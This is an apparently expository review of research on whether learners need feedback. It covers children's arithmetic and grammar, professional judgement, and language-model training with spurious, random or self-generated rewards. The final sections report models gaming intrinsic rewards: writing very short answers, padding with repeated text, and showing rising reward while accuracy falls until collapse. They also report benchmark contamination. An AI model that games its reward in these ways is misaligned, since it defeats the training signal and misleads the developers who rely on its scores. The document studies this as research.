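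Experiments with young children doing arithmetic show that the effect of feedback can depend heavily on its timing and on the children's prior knowledge. In a trial that Emily Fyfe and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published in 2016, second-graders solved 12 problems on a computer. One group saw the right answer beside their own after each problem, another saw all the answers at the end, and a third saw none. What Works Clearinghouse's *The Benefits of Computer-Generated Feedback for Mathematics Problem Solving* (2026), a US government review, reports scores the next day of 86%, 78% and 65%, respectively. The reviewers accepted the trial with reservations because of a problem with its randomisation, and each comparison involved fewer than 50 children.

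A larger classroom experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *Mathematics Practice without Feedback* (2017), 243 second- and third-graders learned a method for solving the problems and then practised in small groups. Children who got immediate feedback did best during practice, but those who got none had greater mastery a week later. The guidance hypothesis about movement predicts the same reversal.

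The children's prior knowledge may explain the difference. Chalkbeat (2015), an education news site, reports a study by Fyfe of 108 children, some of whom were taught how to solve the problems before practising. Feedback helped only the children who had not had this lesson. Fyfe suggested giving feedback when a topic is new and leaving pupils more room to work alone by about the third lesson.

Hattie and Timperley argue the reverse, that feedback helps more when students have a faulty understanding than when they have none, because a complete beginner has nothing to connect it to. Both views may be right, but for different material. A beginner can use the answer to a short sum as an example to work out the method, but a note that an essay's argument is circular means little to someone who doesn't know what a circular argument is.

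Feedback on ordinary homework has had less effect. What Works Clearinghouse's *Providing Feedback on Computer-Based Algebra Homework in Middle-School Classrooms* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 246 pupils in grades 5 to 7. Automated feedback produced no statistically significant benefit on an algebra test taken the same day.

### AI tutors and comments on essays

An AI tutor gives hints, explanations and encouragement as well as information about correctness, so a trial that compares a tutor with no tutor can't show which of these helped. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem in a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. Every pupil used the same mathematics program, with immediate feedback and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor that gave hints and led them step by step through their mistakes.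 Because both groups received feedback, the trial measures the effect of adding a tutor but can't show how much feedback adds to practice alone.

Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On a test a week later, the clearest benefit was a marginally significant advantage of about three percentage points on one practised question, among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

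The three-in-a-row rule is more relevant to feedback. It led pupils without the tutor to complete 4.6 more questions on the first exercise, each with feedback, and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. But the rule alone did not detectably improve their scores a week later.

Comments on essays pose a similar difficulty, because a pupil can improve a draft by following them without learning to write a better essay next time. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial in which 459 tenth-graders wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. Comments from a language model improved their revisions by 0.19 compared with no feedback. *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no statistically significant effect of ChatGPT's feedback. It also found that what pupils learned from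 automated feedback transferred only slightly to new writing tasks.

### Why an effect size can't show that feedback is necessary

An effect size measures the gap between two groups, not how much either group learned. Suppose all the pupils in two schools start with 50 marks, and the standard deviation is 10. In the first school, pupils with feedback reach 70 and pupils without it reach 65. In the second, pupils with feedback reach 55 and pupils without it stay at 50. The effect size is 0.5 in both schools, but pupils without feedback learned a good deal in the first and nothing in the second. A meta-analysis that averages the two effect sizes doesn't show this difference.

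The groups described as having no feedback usually had other help. Their teachers had explained the topic, their textbooks contained worked examples, and some pupils could probably spot their own mistakes. In practice, these studies compare more feedback with less. Their average effect of around 0.4 supports the claim that feedback is useful, but even a much larger average could not show that pupils need it.

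A single negative result can be stronger evidence about whether feedback is necessary. The children who practised arithmetic without feedback and did better a week later evidently didn't need it during that practice, although they had just had a lesson on the method. To show that pupils need feedback to learn a skill, researchers would have to withhold it from one group until those pupils either reached the standard or stopped improving. They would also have to prevent the pupils from checking their answers elsewhere, and few schools would allow all this for a whole year.

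## Observation of children learning grammar and professionals learning judgement

Researchers could not withhold feedback from a child for years to test whether she needs it to learn her first language. Parents seldom correct grammar, however, so they may come close to withholding it anyway. If children still master grammar, that is evidence that they can learn it without explicit correction. Professionals allow a different natural comparison, because some discover their mistakes every day and others hardly ever do.

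In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for corrections in transcripts of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. Parents' approval depended on whether a remark was true and little on its grammar. "Mama isn't boy, he a girl" got the reply "That's right", while a grammatical remark that gave the wrong day for a Walt Disney programme met with disapproval. Parents also did not misunderstand ungrammatical sentences noticeably more often than grammatical ones. In *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman repeated the study with 40 mothers and children and confirmed the finding about approval.

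### The argument for innate grammar

Brown and Hanlon's result bore on an existing dispute. In 1957, the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed that adults teach children to talk by rewarding closer and closer approximations to correct speech. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that he could find no support for the idea that such careful shaping was necessary. Chomsky's followers, called nativists, hold that children are born with much of the structure of grammar.

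Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) set out the argument that nativists built on Brown and Hanlon. Nativists argue that the speech children hear is an incomplete guide to the language, so children are bound to form some wrong rules. In their view, children can't abandon these rules without corrective feedback and don't get the feedback they need, so learning alone can't explain how they succeed.

A standard example is that many children say "goed" for a time, even though they also hear "went". Hiller (2016) points out in *Corrective Feedback in First Language Acquisition* that hearing "went", however often, does not rule out "goed" being correct too. Linguists call information that a sentence is wrong "negative evidence". On this argument, a child who gets none must have some internal reason to drop "goed", perhaps because she expects each verb to have only one past tense.

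The second step of the argument, that children can't abandon a wrong rule without feedback, is doubtful. People often cite Gold's theorem to support it, but Horning showed that when the examples are random, a learner can treat the absence of a form as evidence against it. A child who expects "goed" and keeps hearing "went" could do the same. Ramscar and Yarlett also found that children who said "mouses" came to say "mice" more often by repeatedly producing such plurals, with nobody correcting them. The children had presumably heard "mice" many times, so practice may have helped them recall a form they already partly knew.

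Built-in expectations can also take the place of feedback. Perkins and Hunter (2026) gave a computer model natural sentences and had it learn rules for basic word order and for marking the subject and object of a verb. Some sentence types, such as questions in English, break the usual pattern, but the model succeeded because its set of possible rules was restricted and it could treat the exceptions as noise. This supports the nativists' conclusion that restrictions help, but a restriction that makes learning from examples possible also makes feedback less necessary.

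### Replies that hint at an error

Other researchers disputed the claim that children get no feedback. Parents may rarely say "wrong", but they often react differently to an incorrect sentence. For *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) recorded four mothers talking with their two-year-olds at home. On average, only 3% of the mothers' immediate replies explicitly corrected the child. These corrections concerned meaning, and were at least as likely to follow a well-formed sentence as an ill-formed one.

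The mothers' indirect reactions were more informative. About 26% of their replies were clarification questions, such as "She has a hat on?" when a child had said only "hat", and about half continued the conversation. Mothers were more likely to ask a question after an ill-formed sentence and to continue the conversation after a well-formed one. A child who wants to be understood could reasonably take a question as a sign that something had gone wrong.

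This feedback is a poor guide to what went wrong, however. Six adults who read the transcripts couldn't reliably agree whether a mother was reacting to her child's grammar, meaning or choice of words, though they could identify pronunciation errors. Mothers also questioned good sentences, including 28% of those spoken by one child, Amy. Amy was the least advanced of the four children, and the mother of the most advanced child very rarely questioned a good sentence, but with so few children this pattern is only suggestive.

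In a recast, also called a reformulation, the adult repeats what the child meant in a corrected form, as when a father answered "I climb up daddy" with "you did climb over daddy". This gives the child more information than a clarification question does. In the terms used for other kinds of learning, a recast is a correction, provided that the child recognises it as one, while a clarification question is a noisy verdict.

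Recasts are common, at least in the families researchers have recorded. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark (2003) followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated around half or more of the errors the children made at age two, and fewer as the children grew older. The children sometimes took up the corrected form in their next turn, which suggests they had noticed the difference.

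In *The Contrast Theory of negative input*, Matthew Saxton (1997) proposed that when a child hears the right form immediately after her own wrong one, she can tell from the contrast that the adult's form replaces hers. The same word heard at another time would be just another positive example. To test this, he taught 36 five-year-olds invented verbs with irregular past tenses. The children used the correct form more often and made fewer errors after hearing it in reply to a mistake than after hearing it in ordinary speech.

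This study is good evidence that it matters whether a correct form follows an error, but it measured only what the children said straight afterwards. Saxton and two colleagues later looked for lasting effects in the everyday conversation of 12 two-year-olds. Over 12 weeks, corrective replies were associated with later improvement for three of the 13 kinds of error they studied, while correct examples that didn't follow an error were associated with improvement for none.

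### Whether children use recasts as corrections

Nothing marks a recast as a correction. Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, point out that parents also rephrase correct sentences. For example, a child might say "He turned the light on" and her father might answer "Yes, he turned on the light". If she treated every recast as a correction, she would discard a good sentence. Parents rephrase their own sentences too. To learn from recasts, a child must notice that the reply is nearly the same as what she said, take the difference as a correction, and work out which rule to change.

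Morgan and his colleagues tested whether recasts lead children to drop their errors. They returned to the transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah and collected more than 9,000 uses of nouns that need an article or a similar word in front, as in "the ball". The children left that word out nearly half the time. A second study covered questions beginning with words like "what" and "where". If recasts work as corrections, more recasts should predict fewer errors in the following weeks. Instead, they predicted that the children's later speech would be less grammatical.

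Morgan and colleagues concluded that recasts don't act as corrections, but their finding doesn't show that recasts are useless. Parents may recast most when a child is struggling with a construction, and a child who is struggling now is likely to still be struggling a month later. Frequent recasts could therefore be followed by continued errors even if recasts help.

Later evidence, however, suggests that correction helps children learn grammar. Hiller used the English transcripts in CHILDES, a public archive of children's conversations, and focused on sentences with a missing subject, the most common error. Children who were corrected more often for this error had reduced it more when measured at least nine months later. The association was strongest at an interval of about 14 months. It remained after she allowed for other features of the conversations, but parents who correct more may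 also differ in ways that transcripts don't record. She also examined many intervals, so the peak at 14 months is weaker evidence than if a theory had predicted it.

Observation of this kind can show how much feedback children get, but not whether the feedback caused their learning, because a child's own errors help determine the feedback she gets. A single child who learned a construction without any feedback would show that feedback wasn't necessary for it. But no one has observed a child who heard no recasts or questions at all, and even complete transcripts would omit nonverbal feedback such as puzzled looks.

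### The objection that the signals are too noisy

In *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993), Gary Marcus argued that the debate about parents' reactions to children's sentences overlooked how weak those reactions are as evidence about grammar. He calculated that a child relying on them would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical.

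An example with invented rates shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose a mother questions 35% of her child's ungrammatical sentences and 20% of the grammatical ones. A single question is then weak evidence of an error, because she often questions grammatical sentences too. A child who says the same sentence 92 times can expect about 32 questions if it is ungrammatical and about 18 if it is grammatical. If the child uses 25 questions as the dividing line, the child will misjudge each kind of sentence about 5% of the time. With far fewer repetitions, the count would often fall on the wrong side of the line by chance.

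No child says the same sentence 92 times to find out whether it is right, but a child who pooled evidence across sentences with the same error could reach 92 examples quickly. "See ball" and "want cookie" both lack an article, for example, and Adam left out an article more than 2,000 times in the recorded sessions alone. However, the child must already suspect the missing article in order to know which sentences to pool, and a clarification question doesn't identify it. This is the credit assignment problem again. Recasts avoid much of it because they show where the error is, so Marcus's figure is a stronger objection to learning from questions than to learning from recasts.

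He also objected that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Hirsh-Pasek and her co-authors, for example, found that mothers repeated ill-formed sentences more often than well-formed ones when talking to two-year-olds, but not to three- or four-year-olds. If every child learns to speak grammatically and some never get a certain kind of feedback, that kind can't be necessary. The argument is sound for each kind on its own, but every child may still need some feedback, with different children getting it in different forms.

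His third objection was that some of the differences follow from how researchers define parents' replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so when they repeat a child's sentence exactly, that sentence is nearly always grammatical. The pattern is still useful, because a child whose mother repeats her sentence unchanged has good reason to think it was all right, whether or not her mother meant to tell her so.

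Marcus concluded that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning their errors. His argument that noisy feedback isn't necessary is convincing, particularly since a learner can also use the absence of forms she expected to hear. Such feedback could still be useful.

### Language models trained on the speech children hear

Researchers can give a language model one kind of feedback and withhold all the others, which they can't do with a child. For a comparison with children to mean much, the model should learn from about as much language as a child does. In BabyLM, a yearly competition, developers train models on at most 100 million words, which *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) describes as a human-sized amount. The 2025 competition added a track for models that also learn by interacting with a teacher.

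For this track, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and adults. They then tried several ways to make its replies more suitable. One was to train it to prefer a child's real reply to a remark over a random one. The others used reinforcement learning. In two versions, a larger model generated a reply of the kind a good young conversationalist might give, and the small model was rewarded more when its own reply shared more words with that one or was closer to it in meaning. In two other versions, the reward was a second model's rating of the reply or the probability the larger model assigned to it.

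Most of the tests used minimal pairs, which are two versions of a sentence or conversation that differ in one respect. The model passes an item if it gives the better version the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP and Zorro test grammar, and Zorro uses only words that occur in conversations with children. In the dialogue test, the model has to tell a child's real reply from a random one.

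| Training | BLiMP | Zorro | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 56.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Pairs of real and random replies | 55.6% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| Reward for shared words | 55.1% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Reward for similar meaning | 56.4% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Reward from a model's rating | 55.3% | 65.2% | 60.6% |
| Reward from the larger model's confidence | 55.1% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Competition's comparison model | 72.2% | 77.7% | 58.1% |

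None of the rewards produced a real gain in grammar, and all four lowered the dialogue score. Only the pairs raised that score, and they trained the model for exactly that test. Padovani and colleagues call their work a pilot study. They didn't search for the best training settings, and the reinforcement learning was sometimes unstable. The rewards also depended on whether the reply suited the conversation, so an ungrammatical reply could score well. The result therefore shows that these rewards were insufficient, but provides little evidence about feedback on grammar.

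The comparison model in the last row was trained with corrections from a larger teacher model. Charpentier and colleagues explain that the small model finished an incomplete text, the teacher revised the ending for grammar and sense, and the small model trained on the revision and learned to prefer it to its own attempt. But the small model had also learned from a much wider range of text than conversation with children, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the corrections contributed.

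In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (September 2026), Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi trained very small models on up to 10 million words that adults had said to children. For each kind of reaction parents give, they used real parents' reactions in CHILDES to train a separate reward model, which predicted from a child's sentence how strongly the adult would react in that way. They then had the small models produce sentences and trained them on the predicted reactions.

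One reward, structural alignment, was high when adults were likely to reuse the child's sentence pattern, as in "Mommy eats too" after "I eat". Other rewards depended on whether adults would stay close to the child's meaning, respond warmly, acknowledge what she said, or ask for clarification. An automatic classifier then judged whether the models' sentences were grammatical. The table gives the change, in percentage points, compared with models without rewards, after adjusting for sentence length and the number of non-words.

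| Reward | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Adult reuses the sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Adult doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Adult acknowledges the sentence | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Adult responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Adult stays close to the meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All of these changes except those for acknowledgement were statistically significant. The best result came from reused sentence patterns. Liu and colleagues think these help because competent speakers are more likely to repeat a pattern that is grammatical. Marcus had called this regularity an artefact in his third objection, but here a learner made use of it.

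The paper suggests that recasts may explain the worst result. An adult who corrects "he a lion" to "he's a lion" stays very close to the child's meaning, so the reward model may learn to give the error a high score. A child could use the recast as a correction, but the training turned each reaction into a single number, and the model never saw the adult's words. The study therefore can't test whether recasts themselves help.

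The models produced more grammatical sentences, but none of the five rewards reliably improved their scores on BLiMP or Zorro, which test whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models may have learned to keep to safe patterns. Those rewarded for reused patterns produced sentences such as "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". A learner can make fewer errors by attempting less, as some of the generators in the mathematical results do. The researchers raise another possibility, that the tests cover different errors from the ones children and small models make when speaking.

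They also trained models with an ideal reward, which came from a program that had learned to recognise ungrammatical sentences. This improved both the sentences the models produced and their test scores. The program had learned from sentences in the BLiMP and Zorro collections, so the higher scores partly reflect preparation for the test. Still, the scores show that the training method could change them when the feedback was about grammar.

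A model of this kind can show that parents' reactions contain information about grammar and that at least one learner can extract it, which counters the claim that the signal is too noisy for any learner. But it can't show that children extract this information, let alone need it. The model had no access to tone of voice or facial expressions, and it received a reward for every sentence, whereas a child must notice the reaction and work out what it was about. If the model failed, the result would be just as hard to interpret, because a child may be able to learn from feedback that a two-layer network can't use.

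### Why weather forecasters know how much they know

Adults who make judgements for a living have usually finished their training, and much of what they learn afterwards depends on the feedback their work happens to provide. Weather forecasters get an unusual amount of feedback. American forecasters have published chances of rain since 1965, and by the next day they know whether it rained.

Weather forecasters in Chicago were very good at judging their own uncertainty. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared the forecasters' stated chances of rain with what happened and found a close match. When the forecasters gave a 30% chance, it rained about 30% of the time. Someone whose stated chances match the outcomes is well calibrated.

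A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A better forecaster, equally well calibrated, might say "90%" on 20 of the days, 18 of them wet, and "15%" on the other 80, 12 of them wet. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. It is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.12 for the second.

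In a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead, doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in patients with a cough, all of whom then had chest X-rays. The doctors' estimates were far too high, even when they were nearly sure. In ordinary practice, a doctor may prescribe antibiotics to such a patient, who gets better whether or not he had pneumonia, so the doctor never finds out whether she was right.

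The contrast between weather forecasters and doctors suggests that people learn how much to trust their judgement from prompt, clear outcomes. But forecasters also have computer models and good records of past weather, and doctors have reason to exaggerate the chance of a dangerous illness. A Dutch study by Murphy and Harald Daan came nearer to isolating the effect of feedback. They showed forecasters how their first year of probability forecasts had turned out, and their forecasts improved in the second year. However, every forecaster saw the results, so the extra year of practice might explain the improvement.

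### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle their differences and agreed on two requirements for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

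Fires meet the first condition because they obey physical laws, and an experienced commander has seen many buildings burn. Individual share prices mostly don't meet it, because other traders have already acted on any obvious cue. An investor can't learn a pattern that doesn't exist, even from years of prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein distrust confidence as a guide to skill because people can feel equally sure in both kinds of situation.

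They also describe how feedback can mislead. A doctor in the early twentieth century believed he could sense which patients in his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they did fall ill, because he hadn't washed his hands and was infecting them himself. His feedback was prompt and clear, but it seemed to confirm a skill he didn't have.

Even accurate feedback can fail to change people's minds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped to assess candidates for officer training by watching them tackle an obstacle as a group. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. He and his colleagues still felt just as confident about the next candidates, apparently because seeing a man take charge persuaded them more than a statistic about past cases.

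Their two conditions are plausible and fit the laboratory finding that people learn when the task shows them their errors. But the conditions come mainly from comparing professions, which differ in much more than feedback. They also describe only intuitive skill. A person who lacks quick feedback may still do well by using a formula or looking up the statistics.

### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

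A weather forecaster can see whether it rained whatever she predicted, but many professional decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth made this point in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). An employer learns how the people she hired performed but nothing about the people she turned away, so she can't tell when she has rejected someone who would have done well. Computer scientists call such problems "apple tasting", because a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

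Suppose a manager hires 20 of 100 applicants and 14 of them succeed. Her 70% success rate shows good judgement only if the applicants she rejected would have succeeded less often. If 56 of those 80 would also have succeeded, their rate is 70% too, and hiring 20 applicants at random would have worked just as well on average.

The same 14 successes are compatible with real skill, or with judgement that is worse than chance:

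| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded | Successes expected from 20 random hires | What her choices added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 80 | 8 | 6 more successes |
| 56 of 80 | 14 | nothing |
| 66 of 80 | 16 | 2 fewer successes |

She can't distinguish these cases from her own experience because she doesn't know the rate among the people she rejected. More years of hiring would only make her surer of the 70%, which was never in doubt.

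Einhorn and Hogarth added that a decision can help cause the result that seems to justify it. If the manager gives her new staff good training and attentive supervisors, some who would have failed elsewhere will succeed. She may then attribute their success to her skill at choosing staff rather than to the training and supervision.

To find out whether her choices help, she could hire ten of the rejected applicants at random and treat them like everyone else. About three of them should succeed in the first case in the table, and about seven in the second. If she took six or more successes to mean her choices added nothing, and fewer to mean they helped, she would still be wrong about 7% of the time in the first case and 15% of the time in the second.

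In 1979, after a medical school in Houston had picked its class, the Texas legislature told it to admit 50 more students. Most of the remaining applicants had ranked low in the school's interviews. Richard DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that the 50 did about as well as the students chosen first, both in medical school and in their first year of training afterwards. The school had already used grades and test scores to decide whom to interview, so the result counts against the interviewers' rankings and not against selection as a whole. Without the legislature's order, the interviewers would have continued to see only the success of the students they had picked.

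## Training experiments that remove or falsify a language model's reward

Developers can test how a reward affects a language model by training the model twice from the same starting point and changing only the reward. Several groups have done this with rewards that don't depend on whether the answers are right. In one well-known case, the model's score rose almost as much as it did with accurate rewards.

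### Rewarding answers at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used GRPO, which compares the rewards for several answers to the same problem. Accurate rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* also lists the gains from other rewards:

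| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The right answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Presenting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards are unrelated to a model's answers, so the updates they cause should cancel out on average. The model may drift, but the rewards do not steer it towards right answers.

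The effect also depended on the model. Rewards that worked for Qwen often did nothing for other families, such as Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

### An accidental push towards old habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the result to clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. Developers often update the model several times from the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how far one batch can change it. With a typical setting, once a token's probability has risen by more than a fifth, the program ignores any reward that would raise it further but still applies those that would lower it. Once the probability has fallen by more than a fifth, the program does the reverse.

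*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example that these limits don't affect all tokens equally. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only its lower limit, 0.68, can have an effect, which is to push the probability back up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and small random updates seldom reach either. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most, even when the rewards are meaningless.

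Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes out a solution as computer code without running it. Shao and colleagues found that it did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. The model's answers are more likely to be correct when written this way, so strengthening the habit raises its score. In the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, reports that a test with clipping switched off supported this explanation. He adds that random rewards wouldn't help a model whose habits were less effective, which would explain the results for Llama and OLMo.

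*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping, and its score could fall when clipping was on. The paper also reports that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the tokens, and calculates that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This size comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because random changes mostly cancel out over time while small consistent ones can add up. But clipping can't be the whole explanation if the model improves without it.

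### Whether the model had already seen the test

Wu and colleagues suspected that MATH-500 problems and their solutions had been in Qwen's pretraining text. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

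This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of the test, but not that memory explains the gains from random rewards. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps. Qwen improved steadily when the reward measured how close its answer was to the right one. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they inverted the reward, so that worse answers received higher rewards, performance collapsed.

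However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal answers, and the accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses. A habit that helps with word problems might be useless for this kind of arithmetic, so the failure of random rewards on the new problems doesn't show that memory caused their success on MATH-500.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization inside the model. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen assigned increasingly higher probability to the right answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. Llama assigned lower probability to both. They traced the effect in Qwen largely to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the model's apparent recall by adjusting particular units there. However, they counted a question as leaked if the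 model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

Yan and colleagues also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where Qwen showed no sign of having memorised the problems. Qwen improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Memory of the test can't explain this improvement, and they think the model may have learned to set out its answers better.

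Chen and colleagues argue that memory isn't the main cause. Random rewards did not produce similar gains in a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test, but they did help a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Without clipping, this Llama's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. The Qwen result suggests that having seen the test isn't enough for random rewards to produce such gains. The Llama result doesn't show that the gains can occur without such exposure, because Chen and colleagues say that this model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems.

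They propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that already gets most of its training problems right. If *n* of the *G* answers in a group are right, accurate rewards give those answers a total push of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*, and random rewards remove that push on average. With 16 answers, the push lost is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. This can explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why they improve, since random rewards still don't push them towards right answers on average.

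None of these accounts explains all the results. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 probably came from a combination of recalling the test, better formatting and more use of an effective style, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### Rewards computed from the model's own answers

Random rewards are useful mainly as a check on other methods. Developers who don't have the correct answers more often use an intrinsic reward, which they compute from the model's confidence or how often its answers agree. The simplest intrinsic reward is a majority vote. For example, the model might answer a problem eight times, giving 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The program rewards the four answers of 12, even if 12 is wrong.

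Other intrinsic rewards depend on the probabilities that the model gives to each token. One uses the average of log *p* over the tokens in the answer, which is higher when the model was surer of what it wrote. Another penalises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + ...).

With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, but 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. All these methods assume that a model's answer tends to be correct when the model gives it a high probability or produces it repeatedly.

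He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. For a majority vote, the proof starts from the formula for the best possible model under a penalty for drift. Answers that match the majority have a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer had a probability of *p*, its new probability is

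*p*′ = *p* · e^(1/*β*) / (*p* · e^(1/*β*) + 1 − *p*).

The new model can then vote again and go through the same calculation. In each round, the odds of the majority answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a factor of e^(1/*β*). Suppose *β* is 1 and the model starts with a probability of 0.40 for its favourite answer and 0.35 for its second choice:

| Round | Favourite answer | Second choice | All other answers |
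|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the model's most common answer is right, training takes the model from solving the problem 40% of the time to solving it nearly always. If the second most common answer is right, the same training almost eliminates it. In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way to the optimum, so these changes take longer. The proof also assumes that the most common answer stays the same from round to round, which He and colleagues checked in experiments.

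Sharpening can raise a score a good deal without any information about which answers are right. For example, if a model answers 100 problems with the probabilities in the table, its most likely answer might be right for 60 of them and its second most likely for the other 40. Before sharpening, it solves 38 problems on an average attempt (60 × 0.40 + 40 × 0.35). After complete sharpening, it solves 60 but always fails the other 40, which it used to solve 35% of the time.

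### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote in one run and correct answers in another. On three tests from American mathematics competitions, the model trained on majority votes at first matched or beat the other. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tuned five intrinsic rewards and changed settings such as the number of answers per problem, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

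Different rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, because a token that repeats earlier ones is easy to predict.

He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

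Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. The researchers trained copies of the model on single problems for which the most highly rewarded attempt was usually wrong. The answers to two other problems then went from wrong to right, presumably because the model's confidence was a better guide there. In a more extreme test, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the model's scores on two competition tests had improved. The model can't have learned the right answers from the wrong verdicts, so the improvement must have come from something more general, such as greater decisiveness.

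That small run and other runs with 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, but runs with 512 or more did, even with the same number of training steps. Sharpening each problem separately can't explain the collapse, because in the example with 100 problems, the score would rise to 60 and stay there.

### Why more problems can make it worse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the collapse to parameters that problems share. Some parameters push every answer the same way, for instance by making the model favour a particular number. When there are many problems, parameters that matter for only one of them seldom change, but training on every problem contributes to changes in the shared ones.

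Suppose the shared parameters happen to bias the model slightly towards the answer 7. On problems where the model is undecided, its answers shift towards 7. The majority answer then becomes 7, so training rewards 7 and the bias grows. The bias has less effect on problems where the model is already confident. With few problems, the model settles on a separate answer to each before the bias has grown much, but with many, the bias grows until the model answers 7 to every problem and receives the maximum reward for agreeing with itself.

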